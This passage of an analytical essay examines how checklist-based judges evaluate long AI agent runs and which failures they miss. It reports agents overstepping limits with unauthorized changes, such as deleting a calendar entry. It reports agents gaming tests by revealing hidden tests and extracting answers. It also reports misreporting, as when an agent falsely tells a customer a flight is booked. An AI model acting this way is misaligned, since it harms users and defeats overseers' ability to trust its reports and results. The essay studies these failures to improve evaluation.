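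Annotators and judges should both follow the same list if it describes what the user wants. But if the list is wrong, both can make the same mistake. With a checklist that only required the agent to send Ana a confirmation, an annotator and a judge could both accept the outdated email, and the judge's verdict would count as correct because they agreed. Annotators should therefore give a verdict on the whole run before they see the list, as they did for GCPC.

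### Separating the list from the reading span

The checklist helped the whole-log judges in *VitaBench* and, to a smaller extent, GCPC, even though they had just as much to read with it as without it. The checklist judge in *Odysseys* read more of each run than WebJudge did and still made fewer mistakes. Having less to read therefore can't explain most of the gains in these studies.

There is much less evidence that a shorter span helps. Only *VitaBench* tested one with the same checklist, and the difference was five verdicts in 100. The Universal Verifier and the sub-goal method changed both the checklist and the span, so their results can't be attributed to either change alone. An evaluator whose logs fit in the judge's context could reasonably start with a corrected checklist and the whole log, then test on labeled runs whether windows or selected steps help.

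A better experiment would test nine combinations on the same long runs:

| | Whole log | Fixed windows | Steps selected for the task or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | Test | Test | Test |
| Five fixed questions | Test | Test | Test |
| Checklist written for the task and corrected by people | Test | Test | Test |

All nine judges should use the same model. They should also have similar budgets, because a checklist judge that makes six calls per run has more chances to catch a problem than a judge that makes one. The whole-log judge could give six independent verdicts and use the majority verdict, with a fixed rule for ties.

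Human annotators should have access to the final state and judge each run before they see a checklist. The researchers could also add pairs of runs whose correct verdicts they already know. For example, they could copy a successful 120-step hotel run and change the copy so that the agent switches to a non-refundable rate at step 97. A judge that accepts both runs has missed the late change, and one that rejects both may be too strict.

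The experiment would need far more failed runs than most of these studies had. In *Odysseys*, one method caught 83% of failures and another caught 87%. If two methods with those rates disagreed on one failed run in ten, researchers would need roughly 500 failed runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The labeled *Odysseys* set had about 55.

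## Failures that no requirement names

If the hotel agent had stopped right after step 84, it would have met all six requirements. The room was still refundable, Ana had the current confirmation, and nobody had charged the company card. The run would have passed, even though the agent had just deleted one of the user's calendar entries for no reason.

A more capable judge wouldn't have changed that verdict, because a judge that assesses one item at a time has to disregard everything else. The judge prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu et al., 2026) includes the instruction to "ignore all other implicit requirements". This is sensible, because otherwise a judge might reject R3 over a problem with the email and count one mistake twice. But it also means that a judge that notices the deletion has nowhere to report it.

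Four kinds of failure can get past a checklist in this way:

| Kind of failure | How a hotel run could go wrong while meeting R1 to R6 |
|---|---|
| Unstated expectation | The reception closes at 8 p.m., but the user's train ticket shows an arrival at 11 p.m. |
| Side effect | The agent deletes a calendar entry |
| Forbidden shortcut | The agent gets the price under €150 with a staff discount that the user isn't entitled to |
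| Misleading report | The final message gives the wrong deadline for canceling the room |

### Expectations the user never states

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated iPhone scenarios around things that users expect but don't say. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. A checklist written from the request would cover connecting the AirPods and playing the podcast. But the phone is set to stereo, with the balance far to the right, so the two listeners would hear different things. The agent has to switch to mono, center the balance and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

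The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every item in 48.3% of the scenarios, and on average it met 72.7% of a scenario's items. These scores don't show how often agents disappoint ordinary users, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios where at least one leading model did badly and another got full marks, and the agents couldn't ask the user questions. Newer models may also do better.

Once somebody had thought of these expectations, they became ordinary checklist items. One item in the AirPods scenario requires a balance between 0.45 and 0.55, which any judge can check. Two experts also reviewed each scenario to make sure its expectations were widely shared and not just the author's.

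The hard part is therefore writing the list of requirements. Someone who reads only the request can't know that the balance is off-center. Whoever writes the hotel checklist should also look at the user's calendar and train ticket.

### Side effects

The 931 phone runs could have shown how often an agent completes a task and also does damage, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many side effects their annotators marked. Their simple judge is instructed that further actions after the task is complete don't invalidate success unless they undo it. It would therefore be following its instructions if it accepted the hotel run at step 84. One of the other methods they tested includes a separate question about side effects, but they used only its answer about success.

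*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts the changes that agents make without the user's authorization. Its 201 tasks involve emails, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of authorized changes. A program extracts every successful change from the log and compares it with that list. This would flag, for example, an agent that is asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage and also comments on an internal ticket about it.

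Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% contained an unauthorized change. The figure was 12.8% among runs counted as meeting the user's goal, but that number is misleading because 45 of the tasks have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as meeting the goal. In these tasks the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two have the same subject, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Under a checklist written from the request, the agent would get credit for forwarding either email, just as it would for issuing a refund it should refuse. The 45 tasks account for about 192 of the 252 runs that counted as meeting the goal but made an unauthorized change.

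On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorized change (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%). This is the better figure, but it may be too high for ordinary errands because the tasks contain deliberate traps. An unauthorized change also isn't always harmful, since some users would welcome the comment on the ticket.

Checking whether the agent met the goal catches some of these runs, because an agent that edits the wrong thing often misses the goal too. On the unambiguous tasks, about 144 runs contained an unauthorized change, and roughly 60 of them still met the goal, so a judge that checked only the goal would have passed them.

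Success rates are also a poor guide to which agents overstep. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Some side effects are part of the requested action. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, describes an agent that uploads a software project to GitLab, including a file that contains a secret key. The user authorized the upload, so checking the agent's actions against a list of permitted ones wouldn't reveal the problem, and the judge has to look at what the agent uploaded.

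### Shortcuts that satisfy the items

*OSWorld 2.0* also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for shortcuts. The agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%.

These runs may not all deserve to fail, since an unexpected route to the right result can be acceptable. A user who wants an event in their calendar probably doesn't care whether the agent clicked any buttons, but would care if it read their saved passwords on the way. A shortcut is a failure only if the user, the task or the service forbids it, and the checklist has to include any such rule.

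How a benchmark treats shortcuts can matter more than anything else about it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code for revealing the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

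| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Estimates from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of them robust, and it doesn't believe the model is far ahead of others. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is right for judging whether an agent followed the rules. But the method could overstate the model's ability if some cheating goes undetected, or understate it if the model could have completed some of the tasks honestly.

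A checklist that tests only results has the same weakness, though METR didn't use a checklist for this. An agent can meet the requirement "The program produces the expected output" either by writing the program properly or by copying the answer.

### Misleading reports to the user

Agents sometimes claim to have done work they haven't done. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), an airline agent tried to book a flight and received the error "payment amount does not add up". It then told the customer it had "successfully booked" the flight. Another agent described how much a customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never made the change.

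A general-purpose judge accepted both runs, and a judge with a checklist rejected them. The checklist judge accepted 11.5% of the failed runs, about half as many as the general-purpose judge. But the two disagreed on only three runs, and the figures are consistent with 3 false passes out of 26 failures for the checklist judge and 6 for the general-purpose one. The checklist judge's reasons were also imperfect. The items it marked as unmet for the failed payment included "Successful Authentication", which had little to do with the problem.

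False claims of this kind are easier to catch because the missing booking also violates a requirement. A false claim about something no requirement covers can go undetected, because GCPC's judge disregards the agent's claims and so doesn't treat a false statement to the user as a failure in itself. If the room were refundable until 10 March and the agent told the user 12 March, all six hotel items would pass, but the user could lose the price of the room. Adding one item to every task would cover this: "Every factual claim in the final message agrees with the log."

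### Failed runs with good scores

A run can also do well on a checklist and still reach the wrong answer. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) and *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw biological data and asked for a scientific conclusion. A program compared the conclusion with the accepted answer. Separately, up to four language models scored each run's log against a checklist of important decisions in the analysis, such as choosing the right comparison.

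| | Spatial biology | Single-cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the accepted answer | 47 of 792 | 125 of 1,068 |
| Average checklist score of passing runs | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Average checklist score of failing runs | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pass rate in the tenth of runs with the highest checklist scores | 34.2% | 44.3% |

Some credit for failed runs is fair, since many of the agents did part of the analysis correctly. The last row is more worrying, because most of the runs with the best checklist scores had failed.

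Inconsistent judging can't explain much of this, because the judges' scores correlated strongly, at 0.93 on average in the spatial benchmark and 0.90 in the other. The failures often came at the end of the analysis, when the agent had to interpret its results. In one task, agents had to decide whether a single family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells. No family clearly dominated, but many agents named the largest category, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

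Both papers acknowledge that some failed runs may also have reached valid conclusions that the program didn't recognize. Both use the program's verdict as the official score and the checklist only to see how far an agent got, which seems right.

### When the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for some runs more than others, and the model gradually does more of whatever earned the reward. Checklist scores are attractive as rewards because they distinguish between failed runs. Only 5.9% of the judged spatial-biology runs passed, but 94.2% had a checklist score above zero. Even within a single task, attempts more likely to succeed tended to have somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.34).

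The agent could learn to produce the evidence instead of doing the work. For R4, it could run a command that prints "0.6 km from the station", and the judge would find the distance in a tool output. It could meet R5 by sending Ana the confirmation number without the hotel name or dates.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish vague checklist items from missing ones, both of which a model can exploit. If a checklist for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the response names Paris, a response that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

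Their answer is to attack the list before training begins:

1. One model writes a response that meets every item but has a serious defect.
2. A second model confirms that the response gets full marks, and a third confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model rewrites the list so that the response loses marks.
4. A reviewing model checks that the new items catch the defect and that the other valid items still work.

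This repeats for up to seven rounds. Judges using the final lists picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for lists that a model wrote in one attempt. When the researchers kept the extra responses but didn't design them to exploit the list, accuracy was 72.8%, so trying to exploit the list seems to account for much of the gain. Models trained with these lists did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

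These results are good, but they come from single responses, whereas an attacker for the hotel task would have to invent a convincing 120-step log, or at least describe one. The method also depends on a model detecting the defect, and a model that fails to detect that a distance was fabricated won't repair R4.

Another approach is to keep changing the list of requirements. During training, *DRACO* has a model read new logs and write items for problems that the existing items don't cover, citing the moment in the log that prompted each one. This keeps an agent from exploiting the same gap indefinitely. But a person or a model still has to notice the gap, and scores from different stages of training can't be compared directly.

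A developer can also combine the checklist with a verifier. Qin and colleagues do this with their extra item for the official result, but a failed run can still score 0.9. It would be safer to score every failed run below any successful one, while still ranking failed runs by their checklist scores. Even this doesn't stop an agent from cheating the verifier, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Defenders of checklist rewards can fairly say that other judges have similar problems. When Wang and colleagues trained phone agents, the best agent trained with a whole-log judge completed 45.4% of the easier tasks, compared with 54.6% for one trained with a rule-based checker. The comparison favored the checker because the researchers also used it to measure the results. Still, dropping the checklist doesn't make a language model's verdicts a safe reward.

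### Three ways to look for everything else

An evaluator can give every task the same *standing prohibitions*. The most useful one is probably "the agent changes nothing that the task doesn't call for", which *Task Success Is Not Enough* enforces. Someone still has to write out what each task permits. ToolSandbox's forbidden events instead list what the agent mustn't do.

For the hotel task, the permitted changes are creating or changing the booking, paying for it with any card except the company's, and emailing Ana. A program that compares the log's tool calls with this list will flag step 84. It won't flag step 97, where the rate changed, because the agent is allowed to change the booking. R2 already covers the rate change, though. As with payments, the program is less useful when the agent works by clicking.

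Standing rules can also describe bad behavior more generally. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same 28 items for every attempt, including acting on unclear requirements and misunderstanding the user's goal. One item covers any agent failure that the others leave out.

That item amounts to an *open question*, which is the second remedy. After scoring the checklist, the judge can also report anything else the user would object to. Rosset and colleagues argue that no checklist can list every way a task might go wrong, so the Universal Verifier separately checks the run for unrequested actions with material effects and adds any it finds to the checklist. Buying an unwanted warranty, for example, would almost always make the run a failure, and would lower the score for how well the agent worked according to how serious the problem was.

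The *NorthCUA Technical Report* also assesses the agent's behavior separately from the requirements, because successful attempts can contain unintended changes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has one model summarize the effect of each step and a second model search the summaries for unintended behavior.

Open-ended questions are easy to ask, but judges may not answer them well, since in *AgentHorizon* they identified unrequested side effects less often than any other kind of mistake. Rosset and colleagues report only the combined effect of their design choices, so it is unclear how much their extra pass contributes.

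The third remedy is to have the judge read the log a second time, in windows, with the task text but no checklist. In the hotel run, the judge could notice the calendar deletion in the fifth window (steps 81 to 100).

The evidence for this is mixed. In *VitaBench*, the judge that read runs in windows without a checklist missed most failures, but it had to decide whether the whole run succeeded. Looking for suspicious steps is easier, and Mohammadi's judge did it well on the scripted support desk. Nobody seems to have tested adding a window reading to a checklist.

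False alarms would be a problem. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless windows, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 26% of harmless six-window runs (1 − 0.95⁶). For example, a judge reading only steps 81 to 100 wouldn't know if the user had asked the agent at step 10 to clear that evening's appointments. A flag should therefore lead to a second check rather than an automatic failure.

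The extra costs for the hotel run, counting only tokens from the log, are as follows:

| Remedy | Extra input | Would it find step 84? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes, checked by a program | None | Yes | Tested on email, calendar and ticket tasks |
| Open question added to the whole-log checklist call | None | Perhaps | In use, but no separate measure of its effect |
| Open question in a separate whole-log call | 180,000 tokens | Perhaps | In use, but no separate measure of its effect |
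| Six windows without a checklist | 180,000 tokens | Probably | Only proposed as an addition to a checklist |

The window pass would double the input for a judge that reads the whole log once, from 180,000 to 360,000 tokens, and raise it from 252,000 to 432,000 for a judge given evidence selected for each requirement. At the discount used earlier, prompt caching would cut the cost of the separate open question to the equivalent of about 18,000 tokens. It would hardly reduce the cost of the windows, because each prompt contains a different part of the log.

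When the agent acts through labeled tools, the program should check every run, since this takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on a judge noticing the problem. An open question is also worth adding. The window pass makes most sense for runs by agents that can spend money or delete data, and for a random sample of other runs that passed the checklist.

If a person confirms that a flagged step was a real failure, the evaluator should add an item for it. For the hotel task, "the agent doesn't delete or change any calendar entry" would become R7.
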